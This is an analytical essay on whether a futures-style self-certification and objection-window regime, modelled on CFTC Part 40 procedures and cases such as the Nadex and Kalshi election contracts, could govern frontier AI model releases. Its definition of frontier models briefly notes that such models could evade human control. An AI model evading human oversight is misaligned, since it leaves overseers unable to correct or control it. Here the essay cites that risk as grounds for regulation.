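# Could a self-certification and objection-window regime work for frontier model releases?

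## Self-certification, objection windows and AI releases: the basic ideas

Under self-certification, instead of getting a regulator's permission for a new product, a firm files a formal statement that the product meets the law. Some versions add an objection window, a fixed period after the filing in which the regulator can object before the product goes on sale. Futures exchanges in the United States, supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), usually launch new contracts by self-certification. AI developers have no such procedure for their models, and whether they could use one depends partly on how closely a new AI model resembles a new futures contract.

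A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date, with the price and amount agreed in advance. The CFTC's *Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work* gives the example of a Kansas farmer who has planted wheat and will lose money if the price falls before harvest, so he sells wheat futures to lock in a price. Traders close out most contracts before the delivery date, according to the CFTC's *Futures Market Basics*, and some contracts settle in cash. According to CME Group's *Definition of a Futures Contract*, futures differ from similar private agreements because they cover a standardized asset and trade through an exchange.

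An exchange (legally, a "designated contract market") is a trading venue that the CFTC has licensed. It writes the terms of the contracts it lists and polices the trading in them. The CFTC still decides who may run an exchange but has largely stopped deciding in advance which contracts it may list.

### How certification replaced approval

Until the end of the 1990s, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract and for later changes to its terms. The CFTC's *Revised Procedures for Listing New Contracts* (1999) restates the rationale that good contract design is "the best deterrent to market manipulation". For instance, a badly designed contract on a commodity in short supply gives traders an opportunity to corner that commodity. The agency had already sped up its reviews with a streamlined application in 1992 and a fast track in 1997 (CFTC 1999).

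The exchanges wanted the step abolished. Four of them told a House subcommittee in 1999 that they needed parity with foreign competitors. Daniel Rappaport, chairman of the New York Mercantile Exchange, said detailed review of each contract had "marginal, if any value" and added cost, uncertainty and delay.

In July 1999 the CFTC offered a compromise that let an exchange start trading a contract at once and apply for approval within 45 days. The exchanges objected that traders avoid a contract whose terms a regulator may still change. The Chicago Board of Trade said that marking some months of its soybean oil contract as pending approval had already deterred some trading. This objection matters to anyone drafting a provisional release scheme for AI. The CFTC gave way, and its final rule, in November 1999, let an exchange list a contract indefinitely if it filed a certification by the close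 of the business day before listing.

Even after an exchange certified a contract, the CFTC could disapprove or alter the contract's terms following a hearing, and it could order an exchange to act in a market emergency. An exchange that certified wrongly faced remedial action, though existing trades stayed valid. Only an exchange that already had an active, CFTC-designated contract could use the rule. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange supported this limit because a start-up's first application involves a longer review of its trading systems and self-regulation. The CFTC was therefore accepting certifications from institutions it had already examined. The United States does not license AI developers, so a developer's filing would not rest on a similar prior examination.

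Without an approval review, questions that only the reviewer had the job of asking may go unasked. The CFTC had to weigh antitrust questions when it approved a contract's terms, but it acknowledged in the 1999 rule that it would generally not consider them for contracts that nobody submitted for approval.

Congress wrote the new system into law a year later in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which it passed on December 15, 2000, and President Clinton signed six days later. The CFTC's *A New Regulatory Framework for Trading Facilities, Intermediaries and Clearing Organizations* (2001) says the Act codified the agency's own framework "without significant change". The House Committee on Agriculture's *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2000), a report on an earlier version of the bill, says the aim was to move the CFTC from a frontline role to an oversight role and replace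 specific requirements with standards. These standards, called core principles, are broad statutory duties that an exchange must meet, with some discretion over how. One requires an exchange to apply appropriate fitness standards to its directors and members.

Under the 2000 edition of the U.S. Code, an exchange could list a new contract by certifying to the CFTC in writing that the contract complied with the law. It could also ask for approval, in which case the CFTC had 90 days to act and had to approve unless it found that the contract would violate the law. If the CFTC determined that an exchange was breaching a core principle, it had to notify the exchange and give it 30 days to make changes before taking further action. Approval was compulsory only for material changes to certain farm-commodity contracts in which traders already held positions.

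The resulting filings are mostly routine. A 2004 CFTC list shows that the New York Mercantile Exchange certified a batch of fuel contracts, including one for Gulf Coast jet fuel, on September 30 and listed them on October 4. CME Group, which runs several exchanges, told the agency that its businesses together submit hundreds of filings a year (CFTC, 2024). In June 2026 the agency began accepting a single set of documents for several closely related contracts, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Implements Technical Enhancements To Streamline Product Self-Certification Process* (2026). Major AI releases are fewer and differ much more from one to the next.

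### Frontier models and how developers release them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The word "could" is deliberate, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and nobody can reliably predict which models will have them. An exchange can read a whole futures contract before certifying it, but a developer has to test its model to find out what it can do, and may miss something.

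Lawmakers need a threshold that is easier to apply, so they base it on computing power, the developer's size or tested capability. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes starting with models trained using at least 10^26 floating point operations, a count of the arithmetic done in training, and moving to a capability test later. Only a handful of models on the market reach that threshold. The leading American developers are Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

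The federal government's model testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST develops standards and does not regulate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI give NIST access to major new models before and after release. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies grant such access voluntarily, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The CFTC is in a stronger position because an exchange must submit a contract's terms with every certification.

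A developer can release a model in two quite different ways. In a hosted release, the developer keeps the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, on computers it controls, and customers send requests there. The developer can add filters, restrict access or switch the model off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the parameters. Anyone can then copy and modify them, and an order to the developer cannot recover the copies.

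Model releases became a federal concern in 2026, largely because of what new models could do in cyberattacks. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let agencies examine certain models before wider release. That summer the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Fable 5, a model it had already released, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions, and Thomas judged that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought the improvised approach was working. In September OpenAI asked Congress to require evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block unsafe models, and a company could challenge a block in federal court, according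 to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's reported draft bill would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks (Tech Times UK, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Bill*).

Nobody appears to have proposed the CFTC's listing procedure itself for AI, so the comparison between a futures listing and a model release is analytical and does not describe a bill before Congress. Thomas and others borrow a different piece of financial regulation, the industry body that writes binding rules under a government agency's supervision. An August 2026 article from the Cato Institute comes somewhat closer by calling for fixed deadlines for agency review and a statute that settles whether a developer may deploy under interim safeguards while it appeals. Two former CFTC commissioners, Kristin Johnson and Dan Berkovitz, have also drawn lessons for AI from financial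 regulation. Norm Ai's *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI* (2026) attributes to both the argument that technology-neutral principles remain essential, which concerns the content of rules more than the procedure before a launch.

### From publication to approval

Release rules differ in how much the government can do before a product goes out, and in what happens if it does nothing.

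| Regime | What the developer must do before release | What the regulator can do before release | If the regulator is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Publish its safety policies or test results | Nothing specific to that release | Release goes ahead |
| Notice | Tell the regulator, perhaps with documents or access to the model | Read, test and advise | Release goes ahead |
| Notice with an objection window | File, then wait for a fixed period | Object or suspend, on grounds in the law | Release goes ahead when the window closes |
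| Approval | Apply, then wait for a decision | Refuse, or attach conditions | No release |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That puts them near the publication end of the spectrum. Executive Order 14409 amounts to voluntary notice.

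*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the most fully developed approval scheme. The regulator approves a plan before training begins, sets deployment conditions during training, and then decides whether the model may be deployed in a specified environment, where monitoring continues. One difficulty the paper acknowledges is that a regulator may be unable to specify conditions that are both attainable and comprehensive. Self-certification would not remove this problem, because a developer cannot usefully certify compliance with a standard that nobody can write. Approval also invites lawsuits, and *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. An objection window would probably attract fewer lawsuits, since most releases would go ahead, but a developer whose model the regulator stopped would have much the same reasons to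 sue.

Self-certification and the objection window are separable, and the CFTC's system combines them differently for new contracts and new exchange rules. A new contract can trade on the business day after the filing, which leaves almost no time to object, while new exchange rules go through a longer review.

In AI policy, "certification" can also mean approval by an outside body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, certify developers who opt in. Those developers would then be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Under self-certification, the developer vouches for itself and is accountable for the statement if it is false.

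### Four choices for the drafter

Anyone designing such a regime has to decide what the firm certifies, how long the objection window lasts, what justifies a stay, and what happens if the regulator does not respond.

An exchange certifies that its product complies with the law, and the CFTC's *Self-Certification Filing Procedures* call for the contract's terms and a concise explanation, with evidence, of how the product complies with the Commodity Exchange Act and the agency's rules. This kind of certification depends on there being a body of law to comply with. An AI developer could certify a narrow claim, such as that it ran a set of tests, or a broad one, such as that the model is acceptably safe. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and that certifying a system at a single moment fails if the system changes afterwards.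 Exchanges must keep listed products compliant, and an AI regime would need a similar continuing duty for updated models.

The length of the window determines how much the regulator can learn before it has to act. If testing takes longer than the window, the regime amounts to a notice requirement with more paperwork. But a long window delays every product, including harmless ones, and developers would complain about foreign rivals much as the exchanges did in 1999.

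A stay is an order that suspends a certified product or rule for a limited time while the regulator reviews it. The argument over what grounds a regulator should need to step in is an old one. In 1999 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange wanted the CFTC to be able to disapprove an exchange rule only if it was likely to cause fraud, expose trading to manipulation or threaten the market's financial integrity. The CFTC refused because it considered a plain violation of the law a less ambiguous test. The AI drafts of 2026 differ in a similar way. The Senate talks use the word "unsafe", while Anthropic's reported text uses "imminent, catastrophic". Narrow grounds protect developers from political whim, but they also make it hard for a regulator to act on incomplete evidence, which is usually all it has in the first days of a review.

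The default on silence is the legal result if the regulator does nothing before the window closes. Under the U.S. Code's current *Common provisions applicable to registered entities*, an exchange rule under a stay takes effect when the stay expires, unless the CFTC objects in time. The 2000 provision on optional approval gave the agency 90 days but did not specify what followed if it missed the deadline. Any AI statute should specify this.

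A regulator that raises no objection may have reviewed the release and been satisfied, or may have lacked the staff to review it, and a default in favour of release treats both cases alike. This is tolerable in futures markets because the CFTC can usually correct a bad contract later. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model, though that doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime. With open weights, there is no later correction to rely on. An article in Lawfare makes the general argument that irreversible harms call for intervention before release. By that reasoning, a default that suits jet fuel futures, and perhaps hosted models, is hard to defend for open weights.

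## How a futures exchange certifies a new contract or rule

A futures exchange can list a new contract, or product, the day after certifying it to the CFTC. A new or amended exchange rule has to wait ten business days, and the CFTC can delay it for another 90 days. Summaries of the system often merge these two procedures. Section 5c(c) of the Commodity Exchange Act authorizes both, and Part 40 of the CFTC's regulations gives the details. Regulation 40.2 covers certified products, 40.3 covers products that an exchange submits for approval, 40.6 covers certified rules, and 40.11 covers event contracts, which pay out according to whether a stated event happens.

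| | New product (40.2) | New or amended rule (40.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | One business day after filing | Ten business days after filing |
| Grounds for a stay before the start | A pending false-certification case, or a pending petition to change the contract's terms | Novel or complex issues, an inadequate explanation, or a potential conflict with the law |
| Who can order that stay | Only the commissioners | The commissioners, or staff acting for them |
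| Length of the stay | As long as the case or petition is pending | Up to 90 days |
| Public comment | None required | 30 days, during the stay |
| If the CFTC does nothing | Trading starts | The rule takes effect |

### What goes into a filing

The current product regulation appears in the eCFR's *Listing products for trading by certification* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). An exchange must file:

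- the rules that set the contract's terms and conditions
- the intended listing date
- a certification that the product complies with the Act and the CFTC's regulations
- a concise explanation of the terms, the underlying commodity and the product's compliance with the law, including the core principles, with supporting documents or citations to the data
- a certification that the exchange has posted a notice and a copy of the filing on its own website, where it may black out confidential parts

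The certification can be a single sentence, so most of the substance is in the explanation. The CFTC's 2024 revision of Part 40 uses copper as an example of what the agency expects. An exchange listing a contract settled by delivering copper should name the grade that sellers may deliver, which today would be cathodes meeting a published industry standard. It should also estimate how much of that copper is available at the approved delivery points and explain how it used the estimate to limit speculators' positions. These steps address two core principles, one against contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation and one on position limits. The analysis is manageable because the copper trade, unlike the AI industry, has long had agreed quality standards.

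The CFTC has twice rewritten its regulations to get decent explanations. In 2010 it proposed that exchanges attach the documents they had relied on. ICE Futures and CME replied that the agency might lack the authority to require this, because the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's financial reform law, had changed the statute's provisions on exchange rules but not those on product certification. The CFTC (2011) answered that, on that reading, an exchange would only have to assert compliance and never support it. The agency compromised by requiring a written explanation with either documents or citations, effective September 26, 2011. It had received numerous filings with cursory analysis, and some with no documented evidence. Exchanges were also slow to answer staff questions, which suggested they had not done the analysis before certifying.

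Thirteen years later the CFTC reported the same problem in similar words, citing filings on new commodities such as rare earth metals. It required the explanation to be "complete", effective December 9, 2024. Better Markets, a nonprofit, welcomed the change. Coinbase objected that it would leave little difference between a certified filing and an application for approval, and that the agency had not identified any exchange that had certified illegal products. The CFTC kept the word but said that a complete explanation need not be exhaustive, and that it was confirming the existing standard, not raising it.

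Thin filings probably persisted because they had few consequences for the exchange. CFTC staff can ask for more evidence before or after listing, but Regulation 40.2 does not let anyone delay a product merely because the explanation is poor. An AI statute that relied on developers' written safety cases would need a way to reject an inadequate one before the model is released.

Rule filings differ in a few respects. The eCFR's *Self-certification of rules* requires the exchange to mark its additions and deletions and explain the rule's operation, purpose and effect. The exchange must also summarize any substantive opposing views from its board, committees, members or market participants that it did not incorporate, or state that nobody expressed any. A reviewer can use this summary to find the points of controversy with little effort. Product filings don't require one, but it would be worth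 requiring for AI releases, because the people best placed to doubt a release often work for the developer.

### The product clock

The CFTC must receive a product filing by the opening of business on the business day before listing. A business day runs from 8:15 a.m. to 4:45 p.m. in Washington and excludes weekends and federal holidays. If a filing arrives before 8:15 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, trading can start at 8:15 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2. If it arrives at 10 a.m. on Monday, the earliest listing is Wednesday. The CFTC's online filing guide gives a later deadline, the close of business on the preceding day, which matches the 1999 rule, but the regulation is the text to follow.

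Trading in a new contract can start before the CFTC finishes reviewing it. The CFTC described its 2011 changes as helping staff review products after certification.

Regulation 40.2(c) allows the CFTC to stay a listing while it is pursuing a case against the exchange for filing a false certification, or while a petition to alter the contract's terms is pending under section 8a(7) of the Act. Section 8a(7) lets the CFTC change an exchange's rules after asking the exchange to do so itself and offering a hearing. The regulation forbids the commissioners to delegate a decision to stay a listing to any employee. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) has the same wording, so the 2024 revision did not change this power.

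These grounds are narrow, so the CFTC cannot stay a product under this provision for being novel, complex or badly explained. Nor can it stay a contract it suspects of breaking the law unless it is ready to start one of the two formal proceedings. Regulation 40.12 separately suspends the certification of a novel derivative, but only while the CFTC or the Securities and Exchange Commission determines which of them has jurisdiction.

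If lawmakers copied the product procedure directly into AI law, a developer could release a model the day after notifying the government. To stop the release, officials would have to accuse the developer of a false statement or begin a formal process to rewrite the terms of release, and they would rarely have grounds for either within a day.

### The rule clock

The ten-day wait for rules dates from the Dodd-Frank Act, whose changes to section 5c took effect on July 16, 2011. The calendar below follows a rule that the CFTC receives on the same Monday morning as the product, assuming the CFTC issues a stay on the last possible day. The CFTC chooses when to open the comment period, so the period's opening and closing dates are illustrative.

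| Date in 2027 | Product | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1, before 8:15 a.m. | CFTC receives the filing | CFTC receives the filing |
| Tuesday, March 2 | Trading can start | Under review |
| Friday, March 12 | Trading | Tenth business day of review; CFTC notifies the exchange of a stay |
| Monday, March 15 | Trading | Would have taken effect without the stay |
| Monday, March 22 | Trading | Public comment opens |
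| Wednesday, April 21 | Trading | Public comment closes |
| Thursday, June 10 | Trading | Stay expires; the rule takes effect unless the CFTC has objected |

The 90 days run from the notification and, according to the CFTC's summary of rule review, are calendar days. In this example, the exchange waits 101 days in all, and the agency has 50 days to decide after the comment period closes. If the agency opened the comment period after May 11, the required 30 days would not fit before the stay ended.

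The CFTC can pause a rule if it finds that the rule raises novel or complex issues that require more time, that the exchange's explanation is inadequate, or that the rule is potentially inconsistent with the law. The first two grounds don't imply anything bad about the rule itself. The agency can block the rule permanently only by objecting that it is inconsistent with the Act or the regulations. Pausing a rule is therefore much easier to justify than blocking it. The AI drafts discussed earlier, which rely on single words like "unsafe" or "imminent", would also benefit from separate tests for delay and refusal.

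Staff can order this kind of stay because Regulation 40.6 allows the decision to be delegated. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a division director can refer a delegated matter to the commissioners, who can also choose to decide it themselves. A career official can therefore delay a rule about trading procedures, while a stay on a new contract needs the commissioners.

If the CFTC does not respond, the rule takes effect. The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, sets this default, so the agency could not reverse it by regulation. The exchange also bears some of the risk of delay, because the ten-day period restarts if it substantively amends its filing during that time, unless the CFTC asked for the change.

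After an objection, the exchange can submit a revised rule, or the original with better support, and the CFTC must review it without prejudice. But the objection counts as presumptive evidence that the exchange cannot truthfully certify the same rule, or substantially the same one, so an exchange that simply refiled would risk a false-certification case.

### What counts as a rule

Exchanges might be tempted to avoid the longer wait by calling a rule something else. The Futures Industry Association, which represented brokers, raised this in the 2011 rulemaking, and the CFTC responded by adding "advisory" to its list of things that count as rules. It also restated its position that the definition turns more on substance than on form. In 2024 it added margin methodology, the way a clearinghouse works out the deposits that traders must post. (A clearinghouse stands between buyers and sellers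 and guarantees their trades.)

Changes to the terms of an existing contract also count as rules. An exchange can therefore launch a new contract in a day but must wait ten business days to amend one it already lists. This makes some sense in futures, where traders may hold positions that depend on the old terms. The same timing would be perverse for AI if it applied to every change, since a developer could launch a new model in a day but would have to wait two weeks to fix a safety flaw in an old one.

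Part 40 sets different requirements for different kinds of rule changes. An exchange can change its holidays or dress code without telling the CFTC. It reports typographical corrections and reductions in the minimum price step in a weekly notice. In an emergency it can act first and file within 24 hours, although the CFTC can still review and stay the rule. Some changes to farm contracts still need approval, and clearinghouses that the government has designated as systemically important must give 60 days' notice of rules that could materially affect their level of risk.

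The 2011 revision similarly let exchanges certify a whole class of swaps (contracts to exchange payments linked to a rate, price or event) in one filing. The swaps must share the same pricing source and method, and the CFTC must already have received a product that used them. This gives lighter treatment to products that repeat something already on file. Minor versions of a tested AI model could qualify on the same principle, but the rules would have to define "minor".

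### Asking for approval instead

An exchange can ask the CFTC to approve a product under Regulation 40.3, but typically certifies instead. A request for approval must include an explanation like the one for certification, a description of any outside agreements the exchange relies on to carry out its duties, and a fee. According to the CFTC's filing guide, an exchange can also list a contract by certification and request approval at the same time or at any point afterwards.

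Approval requests and certifications require very similar paperwork and differ mainly in who decides whether the product would violate the law. The CFTC makes that judgment when it reviews an approval request, whereas an exchange that certifies a product makes the judgment itself and is responsible for it. The CFTC relied on this distinction in 2024 when it rejected Coinbase's complaint that complete explanations would erase the difference between the two routes.

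### Event contracts and the 2026 rule

For most products, the CFTC asks only whether the contract complies with the law. For event contracts, the statute also lets the agency prohibit a contract that it finds contrary to the public interest, if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, or similar activity that the CFTC specifies by rule. Exchanges still list event contracts by self-certification, as the law firm Proskauer's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Event Contracts* explains, so the public-interest review generally comes after the filing.

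The CFTC has changed its mind about how to use this power. According to the law firm Cahill (2026), its 2011 version of Regulation 40.11 banned the five kinds of contract outright, without the public-interest analysis that the Act appears to require. In 2024 the agency proposed a broad definition of gaming that would have covered bets on elections, awards and sport. It withdrew that proposal on February 4, 2026 (Gayed, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, 2026). In June it published a replacement, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (CFTC, 2026), and noted that trading on registered prediction markets had exceeded $25 billion in 2025.

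The commissioners approved the final rule on December 4, 2026. It amends Regulation 40.11 and adds Appendix F to Part 40, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so the 2011 version still applied in early December.

EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) sets out the new timetable. The review must begin within ten days of listing. The CFTC gives the exchange its written concerns by day 15, and the exchange can respond with changes or safeguards by day 30. The Director of Market Oversight, with the General Counsel's agreement, may send the commissioners a recommendation by day 60. The exchange can answer by day 70, and the commissioners may issue an order by day 90. Only the exchange can request or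 agree to an extension. If the commissioners issue no order, the contract may stay listed.

If the product listed on March 2 were an event contract on a war, and the new rule were already in force, a review that began on March 12 would end on June 10, the same day the stay on the rule ends in the calendar above. But the contract could have been trading since March. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* noted that the June proposal would also let exchanges list contracts that the CFTC later found contrary to the public interest.

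The new rule also narrows the range of contracts under review. A contract "involves" one of the listed activities only if its settlement depends on whether something in that activity happens, how far it extends, or some contingency within it. The commissioners then weigh factors including the contract's value for hedging and price discovery, the risk of manipulation and the possible misuse of confidential information. They expect to find that contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases. This guidance is more useful to an exchange than the statutory phrase alone. But the agency moved from an outright ban to a weighing of factors while the statute's public-interest test stayed the same, and the use of a power to stop AI releases in "the public interest" could change just as much.

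The CFTC's other prediction-market measures in late 2026 mostly address other matters. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October the agency excluded licensed sportsbooks from the legal definition of a swap and proposed to write event contracts into it. A November rule changed data reporting for some event contracts, and on December 3 the agency proposed limits on advertising, trading bonuses and credit-card funding.

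### False certifications and the powers that remain

Self-certification depends on penalties for false statements. The U.S. Code (2021) makes it unlawful for anyone to give the CFTC a false or misleading statement of a material fact that they knew, or reasonably should have known, was false. The agency can seek money penalties, and it can suspend an exchange's license for up to 180 days or revoke it. Knowingly making a false statement in a required filing is a felony. The commissioners can also stay the contract while a false-certification case is pending.

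An exchange's certification covers more than it explicitly states. In 2010 the CFTC proposed that exchanges separately certify their right to use the prices their contracts settle on. One exchange had recently been threatened with legal action after another firm obtained an exclusive license to the prices it was using, and it had to find another way to settle contracts already being traded. Exchanges called the extra certification vague and outside the agency's job. The CFTC dropped it, reasoning that the general certification already implies this right and that a false certification could lead to a stay.

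It is hard to prove a certification false, because a statement that a contract is not readily susceptible to manipulation is partly a prediction. A later manipulation would not show that the exchange had lied or been careless. It is easier to show that an exchange never did the analysis it claimed to rely on, which is a good reason to require the analysis at filing. The same would hold for a developer that certified a model as acceptably safe.

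The CFTC can act after a contract is listed without proving that the certification was false. Staff can demand evidence that a listed product still complies. The agency can petition to alter the terms under section 8a(7), and the commissioners can stay the contract while that petition is pending. They can stay a rule already in effect in the same way, and they cannot delegate either decision to staff.

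## How often the CFTC has delayed or stopped certified products and rules

The CFTC rarely stops products or rules that exchanges have certified. In its June 2026 proposal on prediction markets (exchanges that list event contracts), the CFTC counted three public-interest reviews of event contracts since 2011. Two ended in prohibitions, and a court later struck down one of those. Exchanges filed many thousands of products and rules over the same period.

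No complete public count of stays, objections and withdrawals appears to exist. The partial count below starts from the CFTC's own history of event contracts and adds cases from its announcements and the trade press. It is probably most reliable for prohibitions, because the commissioners issue a formal order for each one, and least reliable for stays of exchange rules.

| Action | Known cases since 2011 | What to compare it with |
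|---|---|---|
| Stay of a new product | 1: CME's round-the-clock crude oil futures (2026) | About 848 product filings a year |
| Public-interest review of event contracts | 4: Nadex (2012), ErisX (2020-21), Kalshi (2023), Nadex again (2025); the CFTC's own count is 3 | About 5 new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, and at least 131 in 2021 |
| Prohibition after a review | 2: Nadex (2012) and Kalshi (2023, vacated in 2024) | The 4 reviews |
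| Withdrawal during a review | 1: ErisX (2021) | The 4 reviews |
| Stay of an exchange rule | At least 1 (September 2024); no total available | About 1,412 rule filings a year |
| Objection to an exchange rule | No total available; "infrequent", according to the CFTC | About 1,412 rule filings a year |

The filing figures are estimates the CFTC used in 2024 to calculate the paperwork burden of its rules, and both include requests for approval as well as certifications. If 848 product filings a year were typical, exchanges would have made more than 12,000 since 2011, and the CFTC would have stayed or reviewed about one in 2,500. But most of those filings were not eligible for a public-interest review, which applies only to event contracts.

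Event contracts therefore make a better denominator. The CFTC's *Event Contracts* (2024), a proposal the agency later withdrew, put new listings at about five a year from 2006 to 2020 and 131 in 2021, with similar numbers afterwards. The agricultural policy nonprofit IATP (2024) quotes the passage. At those rates, exchanges listed roughly 45 event contracts from 2012 through 2020 and roughly 400 from 2021 through 2023. The CFTC opened two reviews in the first period and one in the second, so reviews were already becoming much rarer relative to listings before the boom in sports contracts.

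These numbers are uncertain. In 2026 the CFTC put the 2021 figure at more than 220. It also reported that over 8,000 event contracts were trading in May 2026, yet one large prediction market alone listed a daily average of 162,000 in April, probably because exchanges often certify a template and then list many specific contracts under it. The combined submissions the CFTC has accepted since June 2026 may also lower later filing totals, even if the number of products does not fall. Releases under an AI statute would be similarly hard to count unless the statute said whether a family of models, or a series of updates, counts as one release.

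### Elections, bitcoin and football, 2011 to 2021

On December 19, 2011, the North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex) certified 14 contracts on the 2012 federal elections, four on which party would control the House or the Senate and ten on individual presidential candidates. The CFTC opened a review on January 3, 2012. In a notice, the CFTC (2012) asked Nadex to suspend listing and trading during the review and invited public comments until February 4. The commissioners prohibited the contracts on April 2, the last day of the review and 105 days after the filing, according to the CFTC (2012) announcement of the order.

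The commissioners reasoned that taking a position in these contracts amounted to betting on an election, which they considered gaming. They also thought that businesses could not reasonably use the contracts for hedging, because nobody can predict the specific economic consequences of an election. Their other concern was that trading might damage the integrity of elections. The University of Iowa had already been running a small election market for research since the early 1990s, under a CFTC staff letter that limited the number of traders and how much each could risk.

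Two days after the order, Nadex (2012) gave notice that it would withdraw, at the CFTC's request, the rule changes it had filed alongside the contracts. The CFTC's *Product Terms and Conditions Rules* (2012) page for that withdrawal lists its status as "Certified". The order is among the documents on a separate page, under the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products*. Anyone counting outcomes by status label would therefore count part of a failed launch as a success.

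On December 1, 2017, CME and the Cboe Futures Exchange certified bitcoin futures, and a third exchange, Cantor, certified bitcoin options. The CFTC did not stay any of these contracts, and both futures contracts were trading before Christmas. In its December 1 statement, the agency said the exchanges had agreed to significant enhancements after extensive discussions with its staff. A count of stays would therefore leave out the CFTC's influence on the contracts before the exchanges filed them.

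The next review concerned contracts on National Football League games. The CFTC received the certification from the exchange ErisX on December 15, 2020. The contracts tracked the usual sports bets, such as which team would win and by how many points. ErisX proposed to limit trading to certain large participants with a commercial connection to the games. It argued that licensed sportsbooks could hedge lopsided bets and that stadium owners and vendors could insure against a losing team's poor attendance.

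The CFTC opened its review on December 23 and received 25 comment letters. On March 22, 2021, one day before the review was due to end, ErisX withdrew the certification. Commissioner Brian Quintenz then disclosed that staff had drafted an order to prohibit the contracts. The case is formally a withdrawal, but the CFTC had effectively stopped the contracts.

### Kalshi's election contracts

In June 2023 the exchange KalshiEX (Kalshi) certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC again asked for a suspension, took public comments and, on September 22, 2023, prohibited the contracts. It repeated the argument that election betting is gaming and added that many states outlaw it. The commissioners also worried that traders might spread misinformation about candidates, and noted that the agency was not equipped to investigate conduct in elections.

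Kalshi sued, and on September 12, 2024, Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity and vacated the order. She did not decide whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest, because that question arises only if a contract involves one of the listed activities. The CFTC appealed but later asked to drop the appeal, which the appeals court dismissed in May 2025.

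The order had stood for almost a year. Winning in court after that long is worth less if the product has a short commercial life, as election contracts do and AI models have so far. A developer that expected to win eventually might still accept a regulator's terms to release on time.

In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC took the preliminary view that the reasoning in its 2012 Nadex order was incorrect, and it proposed to treat elections as contests that fall outside "gaming". The Nadex order is one of the agency's two prohibitions, and a court has rejected the other.

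### Sports contracts since late 2024

In December 2024 Nadex, by then doing business as Crypto.com, certified contracts on sporting events, and Kalshi followed early in 2025. In January 2025 the CFTC announced a review of two of the Nadex contracts and asked the exchange to suspend them. The agency's 2026 count of three reviews omits this review. The CFTC did not go on to prohibit the contracts, and by mid-2026 exchanges were listing contracts on final scores, point differentials, season-long statistics and progress through tournaments.

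The strongest resistance came from the states. Gambling regulators in Nevada, New Jersey and elsewhere told the exchanges to stop, and the exchanges went to court. They argued that federal law gives the CFTC sole authority over contracts on the exchanges it licenses, so state gambling laws do not apply to them. In a 2026 case between Kalshi and New Jersey officials, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals wrote that the Commodity Exchange Act "grants the CFTC exclusive regulatory authority over event contracts". In February 2026 the CFTC filed a brief in the Ninth Circuit supporting Crypto.com's appeal against Nevada.

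The CFTC was now defending its exclusive power over sports contracts but rarely using it to stop them. AI developers have also asked for federal rules that would override state ones. If Congress passed such rules and the federal reviewer seldom objected, the states could not step in.

Opinions about the contracts have shifted too. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the event-contract provision in 2010, said at the time that contracts on events like the Super Bowl would serve no real commercial purpose. By April 2026 she had left office, and in a letter to the CFTC she cited the Super Bowl as an event with "strong commercial value" because it affects advertising, clothing sales and hospitality. The June 2026 proposal kept sport within the definition of gaming but set out factors under which the commissioners would accept a sports contract.

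### Two stays

The clearest example of a product stay is from 2026. By early July, CME had certified crude oil futures that would trade 24 hours a day, seven days a week, and the CFTC said it would stay the contract under Regulation 40.2(c), according to Markets Media's *CFTC Blocks CME's 24/7 Trading for Crude Oil Futures*. The chairman, Michael Selig, said the agency was still examining whether such trading was consistent with the core principles. He called CME's decision to go ahead "wholly inappropriate" and urged exchanges to work with staff before listing novel contracts. Later that month, the CFTC gave the public more time to comment on round-the-clock trading, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC extends public comment period on proposed 24/7 futures trading, energy perps* (2026).

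Selig's explanation sounds like the "novel or complex" ground, which applies to rules but not to products. An agency that mainly wants more time to consider a product therefore has to start a formal proceeding, and the exchange may reasonably feel accused of wrongdoing.

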